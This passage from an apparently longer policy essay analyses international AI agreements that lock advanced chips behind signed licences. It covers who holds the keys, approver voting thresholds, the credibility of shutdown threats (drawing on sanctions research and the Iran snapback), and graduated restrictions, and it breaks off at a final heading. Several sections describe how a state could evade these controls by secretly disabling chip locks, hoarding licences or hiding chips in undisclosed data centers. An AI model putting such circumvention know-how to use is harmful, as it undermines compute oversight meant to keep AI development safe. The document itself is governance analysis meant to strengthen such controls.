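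The company's preferences might not matter much, however, because it has to obey its government. The American kill-switch bill would let the government order shutdowns of AI models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A similar law for chips would give the government control of the company's key, so foreign buyers would have to trust both the company and the government.

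Buyers may also struggle to find out what a company's chips can do. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia staff gave private assurance that the company could track its chips but never put it in writing, and Nvidia has not said so publicly. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They think similar flaws in a chip's physical defences could be even harder for outsiders to spot.

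### Rival blocs holding each other's keys

Under a mutual veto, a state relies on its rival's fear of losing compute in return, which protects it more than a promise from the supplier's government would. But the two blocs are the most likely to quarrel over other issues, so the fear has to be strong enough to restrain them during their worst disputes.

It would also be hard to say which disputes were unrelated. A lagging bloc could use the veto as bargaining leverage, and a leading state that accepted the veto would know from the start that its rival might use it for more than punishing withdrawal. The treaty could list permitted uses, but if one side refused to sign, the chips would stop whether or not its reason was on the list.

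Countries outside both blocs would be in a weaker position. If their chips needed licences from one bloc, they could lose compute in a quarrel and have no way to retaliate.

### Three approvers and one set of rules

Several governments could share the key, so that none could use it alone. How well this works depends on how many signatures the chips need. Suppose three states, A, B and C, are the approvers for a ruleset that applies to everyone's chips and expires unless they renew it.

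- If all three must sign, any one of them can stop every chip in the system by refusing, including its own.
- If two must sign, no state can stop the chips alone, but two can refuse together until the third gives in to their demands.
- If one signature is enough, no state can lose its chips as long as it is willing to sign for itself. But a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and then secretly renew the old ones for some of its data centers. Its chips would have no way of knowing that newer rules existed.

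Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring every approver's signature for new rules but only a majority's to extend existing ones. This protects each state from new rules written against it and keeps the chips running if negotiations fail. With three approvers, though, an extension needs two signatures, so two states could still threaten the third by withholding theirs. Doing so would stop their own chips as well, so the threat would be most believable if they needed AI less than the third state did.

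### Three approvers and one state's licences

Operating licences allow more precise targeting than a shared ruleset because key-holders can refuse them to one state and keep signing them for everyone else. Two states that acted together against a third would then lose nothing directly.

Suppose C always signs for its own chips. In a given year, A and B each have a 10 percent chance of refusing to sign because of an unrelated quarrel. If C left the agreement, each would have an 80 percent chance of refusing. The table shows what would happen if A and B decided independently. The percentages are illustrative.

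| Signatures that C's chips need | Who can stop them | Chance of shutdown over an unrelated quarrel | Chance of shutdown if C leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | A or B alone | 19% | 96% |
| Any two | A and B together | 1% | 64% |
| Any one | Nobody but C | 0% | 0% |

Requiring two signatures removes most of the danger of an unrelated shutdown and keeps much of the threat. But if A and B were close allies and B always copied A, the first two rows would be the same, with a 10 percent chance of an unrelated shutdown and an 80 percent chance after withdrawal. An extra signer protects C only if its interests differ from those of the other signers.

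Any-of-several licensing takes this protection further. A chip would run if any one of a group of major states signed for it, and would stop only if they all refused. If C could not sign for itself but had ten possible signers, each with an 80 percent chance of refusing after C withdrew, the chance of a shutdown would be only about 11 percent. States would find such an agreement reassuring to join, but its shutdown threat would deter only a state that expected every possible signer to refuse.

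The friend might also help in secret. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to Aarne and Petrie's work, points out that showing a signature is enough to prove that an approver signed something. Proving that it did not sign would probably require evidence from every device that holds its private key.

### Larger groups

An agreement with many members could put updates to a vote. If an update needs k of n votes, a state needs n − k + 1 votes to block it alone. For example, if an update needs seven of ten votes, a state needs four to block it. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, but if a state held three votes, the others would still have the seven they needed. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block new rules, because a hostile majority could otherwise slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one country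 used.

Adding approvers makes abuse harder but slows decisions. If every approver must agree, the one most willing to take risks can block stricter rules. Small states might not want to join an agreement run by a few powerful ones, so Aarne and Petrie suggest giving them one approver's seat to share.

The approvers could also change the voting system. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that an update can change who signs future updates and how many signatures those updates need. A majority could therefore vote to take away a state's vote on all later updates, unless the agreement required unanimity for such changes.

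Joint signing also affects security. Petrie warns that a thief with the private keys could produce unlimited licences, while someone who destroyed every copy would disable the chips permanently. If any two of three keys can sign a licence, the system can survive the loss of one key, even if a thief has another copy of it. If all three are needed, a thief has to steal them all, but the permanent loss of one would stop every chip. Petrie recommends storing encrypted backups in different places and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would not unlock them all.

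### How often the question returns

Under Aarne and Petrie's suggestion, the approvers would have to renew the rules every month at first and every three months later. If AI began to develop so quickly that the rules needed constant changes, the approvers might have to shorten the interval again.

A shorter lifetime makes it more likely that a renewal will fall during a dispute. If a two-week dispute begins at a random time, the chance that the rules will expire before it ends is about 15 percent with three-month lifetimes and about 46 percent with one-month lifetimes. With licences that last a week, some chips would need new ones on every day of the dispute.

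Long licences have a drawback too, because a state can delay an update until its current licence expires. If licences last three months, a chip could go without an urgent security repair for that long.

Early renewal could give governments more time to negotiate without making the rules last longer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which introduces the flexHEG design, suggests that states making voluntary commitments could renew them some time before they expire, so that others would have warning if one state seemed about to back out. Approvers could likewise renew rulesets early. If they had to sign a month before the deadline, a refusal would leave a month to negotiate while every chip still worked.

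### When one state no longer needs the signatures

If every approver has to sign each renewal, a government that refuses normally stops its own chips too, which gives it a reason to sign. A state that had secretly disabled the lock on its own chips would not have that reason. Aarne and Petrie warn that such a state could refuse the next renewal, and every other state's chips would lock within one to three months while its own kept running.

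The state could disguise its refusal as an ordinary disagreement about the rules, and the others might spend most of the remaining time negotiating. They would also need its signature to lift the restrictions on their own chips.

If a majority could extend the rules, the other states' chips would keep running under the old restrictions, but those states could not fix the flaw if a repair needed everyone's signature. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests requiring more signatures for major changes than for small adjustments within an agreed range. Approvers could similarly let a majority approve urgent repairs, but they would need a way to check that a supposed repair did not contain new restrictions aimed at one state. A repair also would not restore control over chips that the cheating state had already freed.

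### Limiting what the switch can stop

A baseline ruleset would reduce the damage from misuse of the key, because the computing the ruleset protects would keep running even if whoever held the key refused to sign. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* compares such a ruleset to a bill of rights. Small clusters would qualify only if their outside connections were too slow for an owner to combine the clusters. Authorities would also have to sign each approved model, with its safeguards, in advance.

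If the authorities signed most popular models, many data centers could run entirely on the baseline and never need an operating licence. A key-holder in an unrelated dispute could then stop its opponent from developing new AI but could not shut down the opponent's banks or hospitals.

The guarantee is valuable because nobody can revoke it, but this also makes mistakes permanent. If someone found a loophole in the baseline, the key-holders could not force owners to install a fix. People might discover only after years of use that an approved model was dangerous. The baseline is also hard to set, because a generous one would leave little for the agreement to control and a very restrictive one would be almost the same as a complete shutdown. If each state could approve models for its own chips, it could use that power to escape the international rules.

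Aarne and Petrie's idea of applying the veto only to research chips has a similar aim, but as AI systems do more of the research, those chips may become harder to distinguish from chips that serve customers. Aarne and Petrie observe that a state with more compute could run more AI research assistants and so improve its algorithms faster. A data center that appeared to be running an approved model for customers might also be using that model to design its successor.

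Aarne and Petrie think that even if research could be perfectly separated from other uses, a major power would probably still find it unacceptable to be indefinitely unable to do advanced AI research.

### Making the signers and the hardware easier to trust

Safeguards could also make it harder to secretly keep outdated rules in force. Chips could report which rules they were using and block a return to an earlier version. A state could evade this by claiming that some chips were lost in transit and then running them in a hidden data center. Another safeguard would keep each approver's private key inside a secure device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting renewals. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of that device to future research.

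Agreed limits on future rules might also help. For example, the chips could accept only updates that loosened the rules, so a state would know that nobody could later add an off-switch. But the approvers then couldn't tighten the rules if they discovered a new danger. A general ban on rules that disadvantage particular states would be more flexible, but Aarne and Petrie think it would be hard to express precisely enough for a chip to check.

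Governments also have to trust the hardware that checks the signatures. If two blocs cannot agree on a design, each could make its own security processor to the same specification, and every chip would contain both. The chip would lock if the processors' outputs did not match. Aarne and Petrie suggest sealing the pair inside two enclosures, one from each bloc. Countries outside the blocs could trust the chips as long as they did not think the blocs were colluding. If security added 5 percent to the cost of a chip, duplication might raise this to 10 percent.

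Duplicate processors protect well against secret unlocking. If one bloc built a way to ignore the rules into its processor, the other bloc's processor would give a different answer and the chip would lock. But duplicate processors do not prevent a secret shutdown, because a bloc could stop the chip just by making its own processor give a different answer. Both designs would still need careful inspection.

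Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc build the sealed enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want to make them hard for the other to open. They advise against having the blocs build each other's processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

### An international agency

An international agency has no trade or territorial disputes of its own, so it is the most promising single key-holder, provided that its members cannot use it to pursue their own disputes.

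Much would depend on the agency's instructions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a trusted authority approve or deny licences according to current risk, legal status and compliance with safety rules. Those criteria would let the agency respond to unexpected dangers, but "current risk" is vague enough that a powerful member could argue for cutting off an opponent. A state would have less to fear if the agency could refuse a licence only after a formal notice of withdrawal or a specific finding by inspectors, but the agency would then be slower to respond to anything the treaty's drafters had not foreseen.

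The agency would also have to keep its keys somewhere, and the host government might seize them. It could divide them among several countries so that no single host could sign licences or block them. The agency would then have to work out how many host governments acting together could sign or block a licence, as with the approvers in joint signing.

An agency could also influence states without any power over chips they already own. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States that committed to safe and secure chip practices and passed compliance checks could buy large numbers of advanced chips. A state that lost its approval in an unrelated quarrel would miss out on new chips, but its existing ones would keep working. States would therefore have less to fear from the agency,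 but they would also lose less at first by leaving the agreement. Their losses would grow as their chips became outdated, unless they could make their own.

### What recent proposals choose

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would concentrate most advanced computing in a few facilities supervised by a new international organisation. It would divide the power to stop AI work between the organisation and its member states. The organisation could respond to violations by cutting off a state's access to the most advanced models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing in general. Harsher penalties would need the support of more members.

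The member states would also have collective off-switches that they could use without the organisation's permission. The proposal gives about 30 percent of members as an illustrative threshold for activating them, but leaves open a higher one, possibly above half. At 30 percent, six members of a twenty-member organisation could shut down another member's chips, so a state would need at least fifteen members, including itself, to be willing to leave its chips running.

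The low threshold should prevent a group of states from protecting a dangerous project by refusing to act. But it would do little to reassure a state that had quarrelled with a large alliance. Six allies could switch off its compute over a trade dispute even if the other thirteen members objected. If the threshold were eleven, the same alliance would need to persuade five more members, but ten states could protect a dangerous project. With only three members, the 30 percent rule would let any one act alone.

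As a final safeguard, the proposal would let individual states attack the facilities, which the organisation would build far from cities to limit casualties. Members could then stop the organisation if someone captured it, but only by force.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, relies more on inspected facilities. It would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be kept in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, while the parties developed tamper-resistant controls that might allow fewer visits. If a state broke the rules, the others could respond with diplomacy and sanctions, and eventually with stronger action to disrupt its AI work.

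Koopmanschap and Barten note that gathering chips in this way would let a facility's operator cut the power to all of them from one place. That is a simple off-switch, but the operator would normally answer to the host country's government. Inspectors could confirm that the power was off, but the government could expel them and turn the power back on.

Unless the parties added the draft's optional multi-country licences, a state could keep its compute during an unrelated quarrel. It could also keep it after leaving the agreement, and the others would have to rely on slower penalties. Smaller countries would still depend on the great powers, because the coalition would have to approve every medium-sized training run and the United States and China would at first be the only members of its governing council.

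## Whether the threat would be believed and carried out

A state thinking of leaving an AI agreement has to judge whether the key-holders would really stop signing its licences. In the earlier hostage example, a state gains 6 by leaving and loses 15 if all its compute is shut down. If the state thinks a shutdown has probability q, it expects to lose q × 15 by leaving, so the threat deters it only if q is above 6/15, or 40 percent. If licences covered only half of its compute, q would have to be above 80 percent.

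A shutdown threat can fail against a state that would suffer badly from a shutdown but doubts it will happen. The main reason for doubt is that a shutdown would also hurt the key-holders.

### What a shutdown would cost the key-holders

The country that supplies the chips would lose business by shutting them down, but it would lose some of that business anyway, because the parties to the agreement would be unlikely to keep selling chips to a state that had withdrawn. More worryingly, other buyers might look for another supplier unless they believed that withdrawal was the only reason for the shutdown.

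Chip companies would probably lobby against a shutdown. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, points out that Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell have earned more in China than in the United States. The US chip industry's association warned in 2023 that export controls risked "harming the U.S. semiconductor ecosystem". Much of the companies' revenue in China comes from ordinary processors and phone chips, which would not need licences, but a state whose data centers had been shut down might retaliate against those products too.

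A shutdown could also hit companies in countries that had complied, because a licence applies to a chip regardless of who is using it. If a departing state had 200,000 licensed chips and foreign companies rented 30 percent of them, refusing licences to the whole fleet would stop 60,000 chips that those companies depend on. The key-holders could warn these companies to move their work elsewhere, but this would delay the shutdown. A state that planned to leave could protect itself by renting out capacity cheaply to companies in the key-holders' own countries.

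A shutdown would be harder to defend in public if it harmed civilian services. Sabatini and Isard (2025) describe concern about how sanctions affect local populations and humanitarian work in war zones. If hospitals or payment systems ran on the disabled chips, the key-holders would face the same criticism. A baseline ruleset would spare such services and so make the threat easier to carry out.

The last drawback of a shutdown is the risk of retaliation. Even without a mutual veto, the target could respond by restricting trade, as China did in 2025 with exports of rare earth minerals.

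### When the key-holders would go ahead

In *Talking to the Hand*, Morgan and Kobayashi (2021) describe a game that helps show how much these costs matter. A sender threatens sanctions, and the target gives in or holds out. If the target holds out, the sender either imposes the sanctions or backs down. The sender does not know whether sanctions would make the target give in.

Suppose that bringing a departed state back is worth 10 to the key-holders. A lasting shutdown would cost them 4, and a short one that ended with the state's return would cost them 2. If the chance of a return is p, a shutdown is worth

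p × (10 − 2) − (1 − p) × 4,

while backing down is worth 0. The key-holders go ahead when p is above one third. If both costs doubled, p would have to be above 57 percent.

Most sanctions benefit the sender only if the target gives in, but a chip shutdown stops forbidden work even if the state never returns to the agreement. If stopping that work is worth 5 to the key-holders and they lose 4 from a lasting shutdown, they still gain 1, so they have a reason to go ahead whatever they expect the state to do. This makes the threat easier to believe than an ordinary trade threat, though less so if the state has enough unlicensed chips to carry on. Large losses can also remove this advantage. If the key-holders lost 8 from a lasting shutdown and 4 from a short one, they would again need a better than one-in-three chance that the state would return.

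The game leaves out one kind of target, a state that would give in to the threat of sanctions but stand firm once they began, because even brief sanctions would do nearly all the damage. Morgan and Miers, who devised the game in 1999, considered such a target peculiar, but a chip shutdown might create one. If a week without service sent an AI company's customers permanently to foreign rivals, new licences in the second week would repair very little of the damage. The state would then have little reason to return to the agreement, even though it had feared the shutdown beforehand.

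### Ordering a shutdown or letting licences lapse

If all the key-holders must agree before acting, a shutdown is more likely when chip licences lapse unless renewed than when a shutdown needs an order. Suppose that five governments share the key, and that all five must agree either to order a shutdown or to renew the licences. After a real withdrawal, each has a 90 percent chance of wanting a shutdown, independently of the others. They would order one only 59 percent of the time, because a single reluctant government could block it. With renewals, the chips would keep running only if all five chose to forgive the withdrawal, which has a chance of one in 100,000.

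In ordinary times, requiring renewals to keep chips running is more dangerous than requiring an order to shut them down, because an order would almost never go through by accident. If each government had a 2 percent chance in any year of refusing to sign a renewal because of some unrelated deadlock, a complying state would have about a 10 percent chance of losing its chips that year.

Technical errors would add to the risk. If one renewal in a thousand failed, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 5 percent for a state with weekly licences and 31 percent for a state with daily ones. A grace period of a few days would resolve most such failures but would help less in a deadlock, where every official may be acting as intended.

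An expiring licence alone doesn't make the penalty automatic. Key-holders would probably have a computer sign the many requests that arrived each day, and it would keep signing until an official stopped it. That official would face almost the same decision as one who had to order a shutdown. To make the penalty automatic, the treaty would have to end the authority to sign whenever a state gave notice of withdrawal, so that governments had to decide to keep the chips running.

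### The return of United Nations sanctions on Iran

The United Nations has used a penalty that returned by default. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and other countries agreed to lift sanctions. Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal and included a "snapback" clause, which worked as follows:

1. Any party to the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance".
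2. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
3. If the Council did not adopt that resolution, the provisions of six earlier sanctions resolutions applied again after the thirtieth day.

Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions, but under this clause the United States, Britain or France could veto continued sanctions relief. Sievers and Daws, in a 2020 update to their handbook *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, note that some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto". Sanctions would also return if the resolution to continue relief got too few votes.

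Britain, France and Germany sent the notification on 28 August 2025. They planned to use the 30 days to negotiate an extension with Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. They wanted Iran to resume talks with the United States, meet its inspection obligations and deal with its highly enriched uranium, but the two sides did not agree. On 19 September, four of the Council's fifteen members voted to continue sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, a last attempt to extend the relief failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

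Iran's supporters could not stop the process once it had begun, but three governments had to decide to begin it. They opened the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020, after Iran abandoned its remaining limits, and then extended the deadline indefinitely. They sent the notification that began the process more than five and a half years later, when their right to do so was about to expire. An AI treaty with a similar clause would be open to the same delay if a shutdown depended on someone declaring a violation, but not if a formal notice of withdrawal triggered it.

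The threat of snapback sanctions did not keep Iran within the nuclear deal's limits, but it may have had little force by the time Iran exceeded them. The United States had left the deal in 2018 and put heavy economic pressure on Iran, so Iran had already lost much of what it stood to gain by complying. Similarly, a state that had already lost most of its chips would have little to fear from a shutdown.

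China and Russia also deny that the sanctions validly returned. At a later Council meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, China called on other countries to treat the measures in Resolution 2231 as having ended on schedule, and Britain rejected this. Sanctions are weaker when major trading partners will not enforce them, but a chip without a licence stops working even if other governments reject the decision.

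### What Iran did afterwards

Before the sanctions returned, *UN Security Council moves to impose "snapback" sanctions on Iran* (Axios, 2025) reported that Iran was likely to cooperate less with inspectors and might leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. President Masoud Pezeshkian said on 26 September that Iran would stay in the treaty. But *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran said it would suspend an arrangement to restart International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, made less than three weeks earlier. The inspectors' work would have included looking for 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

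Iran later let inspectors visit some undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but not those that Israel and the United States had bombed. In June 2026 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, and in September it voted to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In late November Iran was still a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had several withdrawal bills ready and was waiting for its leaders to decide, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026).

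The sanctions did not cause all of this. Iran had already suspended cooperation with the inspectors after the bombing of June 2025, three months before the sanctions returned. Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026) reports that Iran's top security official has linked withdrawal to renewed attacks. The case gives little support to the fear that an automatic penalty will quickly drive a state out of a treaty. But it shows that a state can remain a member for over a year while refusing the inspections that make membership useful. Iran has offered to accept verification again only as part of a wider deal.

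### How often economic threats work

The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset covers many more cases. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) explains that researchers searched news archives for cases in which states threatened or imposed economic restrictions to change another state's policy, then summarized each case and coded its details. They found 1,412 cases, of which 845 led to sanctions and 567 went no further than a threat. The United States was the main country threatening or imposing sanctions in almost half of all cases, and almost half were purely trade disputes.

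The target gave in at least partly in 384 cases, which is 27 percent of all cases and 37.5 percent of those with a known outcome. If negotiated settlements also count as successes, the figures rise to 41 and 56 percent. Morgan and Kobayashi used the stricter definition to follow 625 threats from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sender threatens sanctions | 625 | Target gave in in 134 cases (21%) |
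| Target holds out | 491 | Sender imposed sanctions in 285 cases (58%) |
| Sanctions begin | 285 | Target gave in in 93 cases (33%) |

Targets that defied a threat escaped sanctions 42 percent of the time. If a state thinking of leaving an AI agreement expected the same odds, it would put the chance of a shutdown at 58 percent. In the hostage example, that chance would deter the state if all its chips needed licences, but not if only half did.

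Threats produced 134 of the 227 successes in the table, although the table might suggest that they work less well than sanctions. A study of imposed sanctions alone would have missed all 134. Drezner (2003) points out in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that targets who would rather concede than suffer sanctions have a reason to concede early, so the sender imposes sanctions mainly on the stubborn ones. This is a selection effect, in which the way cases enter a sample distorts what the sample seems to show.

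A treaty clause would create a larger selection effect. The United States has laws that threaten sanctions against any country that sponsors terrorism or tests a nuclear device, but TIES counts a case only when a country breaks one of these laws. Otherwise it would include a huge number of "successes" against countries that never intended to do these things. A shutdown clause would be the same kind of standing threat. If twenty states joined an AI agreement, eighteen stayed, and one of the two that left came back after losing its chips, the TIES method would give two cases and a success rate of 50 percent. It would leave out the eighteen that stayed, although the clause might have kept some of them in.

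Morgan and Kobayashi also found that threats worked less often when sanctions would have cost the sender heavily, but this relationship became too weak to be sure of once they allowed for trade, alliances and types of government. Threats over security issues also succeeded less often than others, which is discouraging for an AI agreement. Threats were more successful when they clearly stated what the target had to do, and a treaty could easily spell that out. Overall, senders and targets did not seem to weigh each other's costs as the game predicts.

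These findings call for some caution. *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* (Demena and van Bergeijk, 2025) reviewed 37 studies because almost four decades of research had not settled which factors matter, or even whether some of them help or hurt. The TIES data also end in 2005, and *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) reports that governments have used sanctions much more in the past decade.

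### Why adversaries concede least

A target may believe a threat and still refuse to give in. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) compares two cases from the early 1990s. United Nations sanctions cost Iraq about half of its pre-war national product after it invaded Kuwait, but Iraq gave up no Kuwaiti territory until a coalition used force. The United States put far milder pressure on Israel by withholding $10 billion in loan guarantees, and a new Israeli government agreed to freeze the building of new settlements in the occupied territories.

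Drezner explains the difference by how much conflict the two sides expect in future. A state that gives in to an adversary loses whatever it concedes and may also be in a weaker position in their next dispute. An ally worries less about future disputes and can concentrate on the immediate losses. The sender, however, is more willing to sanction an adversary than a friend, even if the sanctions do the sender considerable harm.

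| | Allies | Adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions hurt the target far more than the sender | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Sanctions hurt the target only slightly more | No attempt at coercion | Minor concessions |

The United States and China would be in the right-hand column. If they depended about equally on licensed chips, a mutual veto would put them near the bottom of it, because a shutdown would do similar harm to both. The veto would then be fair, but for the same reason it would be a poor way to extract concessions.

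But a state that stays in an agreement is keeping to terms it has already accepted, so it concedes nothing new to its rival. Drezner's argument applies much more strongly to a state that has left, had its chips shut down and now faces a demand to return. Key-holders should therefore find it easier to prevent a withdrawal than to reverse one.

Chip shutdowns also differ from past sanctions in what alternatives the target has and what it is asked to give up. Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, argues that sanctions work best when the target has few alternative markets or technologies. A state with no other source of advanced chips would be in a worse position than most targets in TIES, which could often trade with someone else. But many TIES cases were about tariffs and similar matters, on which a government could give way without sacrificing a vital interest. China Focus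 cites the political scientist William Norris, who thinks that no amount of economic pain will make a state give up an interest it considers existential. Some governments may come to see advanced AI as such an interest.

### When a state would believe the threat

The threat would be easiest to believe if a state had formally announced its withdrawal and the treaty then ended the key-holders' authority to sign its licences. It would also be more believable if the shutdown affected only research chips, few foreign companies shared them, and the departing state could not shut down the key-holders' chips in return. The state would also expect a shutdown if its AI work seemed close to giving it a decisive advantage, because the key-holders would then gain most from stopping that work.

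A government would have more reason to doubt the threat if the key-holders only suspected it of cheating and all of them had to agree to a shutdown. They could argue about the evidence for months, and those with the most to lose could refuse to agree without more evidence. A mutual veto would give the government further reason for doubt if both economies relied heavily on their chips.

An ally of the key-holders might also expect them to hesitate. If Drezner's argument is right, the ally would probably give in to a serious threat, but the key-holders would have to be willing to harm a friend. If they let the ally leave with its chips still running, the next state to consider leaving could cite that as a precedent.

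## Whether graduated restrictions control escalation or feed it

Key-holders who are reluctant to shut down a withdrawing state's data centers could instead warn it, shorten its licences, slow its chips or block some uses, and keep a full shutdown in reserve. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as a last resort. They expect that tools which let permitted work continue would make governments more willing to adopt an agreement. Of the eight proposals they compare, five include limits on the links between chips, but only two include limits on speed.

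### Six steps from a warning to a full shutdown

The steps below combine tools from several proposals, in rough order of how much the state loses. The timings assume its chips run on 30-day licences.

| Step | What the state loses | How soon | How to reverse it | Could it look like a fault or an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Nothing yet | At once | Withdraw the warning | No, if it is in writing |
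| Shorter licences | Time to react to a later refusal | Over 30 days | Issue longer licences at the next renewal | No, but later faults look more alarming |
| Reduced speed | Part of all its computing | Over 30 days | Restore full speed at the next renewal | Yes, easily |
| Limits on linking chips | Large training runs | Over 30 days, or longer if technicians must alter the network | Quickly in software, slowly if they rewired it | Yes, like a network fault |
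| Halt to research chips | Development of new AI | Over 30 days | Sign new licences | Unlike a fault, but possibly like sabotage |
| Halt to all chips | Everything that runs on licensed chips | Over 30 days | Sign new licences, though lost customers may not return | Possibly like the start of a war |

Most of the steps take 30 days because key-holders cannot recall a licence they have already signed. A state could extend this delay by hoarding licences. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives a sample licence for 10^15 clock cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week. An owner with ten spare licences for each chip could keep the chips running for more than two months after the key-holders stopped signing. Petrie suggests requiring proof that a chip has used its old licences before it receives new ones.

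In the same design, a chip that runs out of licences sends an error message and a request for more. Its operators would then know that the chip was not broken, but not whether someone had refused the licence or a computer had failed to deliver it. Operators would find it harder to tell why a chip had slowed unless it sent a similar message, because chips also slow down when they overheat or run short of power.

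Another weakness of reducing chip speed is that the state can choose what to give up. Suppose it uses 30 percent of its compute for forbidden research and 70 percent for everything else. If the key-holders halve the speed of every chip, the state can move chips from other work and continue the research at full pace. Hospitals, businesses and other users would then bear the whole loss, with their share falling from 70 percent of the original compute to 20 percent.

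Limits on the links between chips are more selective, because chips that train a model together have to exchange corrections to all its parameters, while a chip that answers questions sends out only a few bytes for each word. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and very slow links to anything else. Ansari describes an idea, which grew out of a request for comment by US export-control officials, to limit links outside an approved group of chips to less than one gigabyte a second. At that speed, a single full exchange for a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take more than half an hour, and an ordinary training run needs many thousands of exchanges.

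But new training methods need much less communication between chips. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Ansari also notes that nobody has published an analysis of which limit would stop the largest training runs and still allow legitimate scientific computing. Limits on the links between chips also do little about models that already exist. Barnett and colleagues point out that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to restrict its use, and restrictions on training matter less.

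Barnett and colleagues place data-center restrictions, including limits on links, in their highest class of readiness. But these restrictions need people or equipment inside the building, and a withdrawing state could remove them. They would therefore be more useful during a notice period, while the state still had to admit inspectors, than after it had left the agreement. Limits built into the chips would keep working after inspectors left, but Ansari rates them as speculative.

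Halting only the research chips would stop the forbidden work most directly, if the parties had sorted the chips by use beforehand and the state could not move research onto the others. The halt would also be fairly easy to recognise as deliberate, because a broken cable or a software fault would rarely stop every research chip and spare the rest.

### Why small steps might work

The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn popularized the idea of gradual escalation in *On Escalation* (1965). His "escalation ladder" has 44 rungs, from an "ostensible crisis" to "spasm or insensate war". Kahn wanted to show that a conflict between nuclear powers could stop at many points between peace and total destruction. He marked thresholds between groups of rungs, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon, where both sides would see that the conflict had changed in kind.

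The graduated restrictions on chips have two fairly clear thresholds. The first is when the key-holders slow the state's chips, because until then it loses no computing. The second is when a halt extends beyond research chips to those that run civilian services. Governments that wanted to contain a dispute could agree to stop before either threshold. Limits on link speed have no such natural stopping point, because one gigabyte a second is no more obvious a limit than two.

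Smaller threats are also easier to believe. Schelling advised negotiators to divide a threat that is too large to be credible into a series of smaller ones, so that carrying out the first shows they are serious about the rest. This could help in the earlier hostage example, where a state gains 6 by leaving and loses 15 in a full shutdown. If the state sees only a 30 percent chance of a full shutdown, it expects to lose 4.5, so it leaves.

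Suppose the key-holders plan to take away a tenth of a state's compute, then half, then all of it. The state thinks there is a 95 percent chance that they will reach the first step, a 60 percent chance that they will reach the second, and a 30 percent chance that they will reach the third.

1. Losing the first tenth costs 1.5, so the state expects to lose about 1.4.
2. Going from a tenth to a half costs another 6, which adds an expected 3.6.
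3. Going from a half to everything costs another 7.5, which adds an expected 2.3.

The expected loss is about 7.3, so the state stays, even though it thinks a full shutdown is no more likely than before.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling had a different explanation of how limited steps put pressure on an opponent. A government may not be able to convince anyone that it would deliberately start a disaster that would ruin it too. But it can credibly take a step that creates a risk of disaster by making it possible to lose control of events. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". He compared the brink of war to a slope that gets steeper, where a climber may slip and drag down a companion on the same rope.

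Under a mutual veto, shorter licences would make it more likely that a technical failure, a missed deadline or an angry official sets off a shutdown on both sides. Suppose each side would lose 20 units in a mutual shutdown, and each month of the dispute carries a 5 percent risk of one. Over seven months the risk reaches about 30 percent, so each side's expected loss is about 6 units. A state that gained 6 units by leaving would then do no better than if it had stayed, and would do worse if the dispute lasted longer.

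The key-holders run the same risk, so the pressure works best for the side that minds the risk less. The pressure also depends on accidents that a careful designer would try to prevent. A grace period for late licences or a hotline between the two governments makes a mistaken shutdown less likely, and weakens the threat by the same amount. Most members would probably prefer the grace period to a stronger threat.

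### How small steps can make a dispute worse

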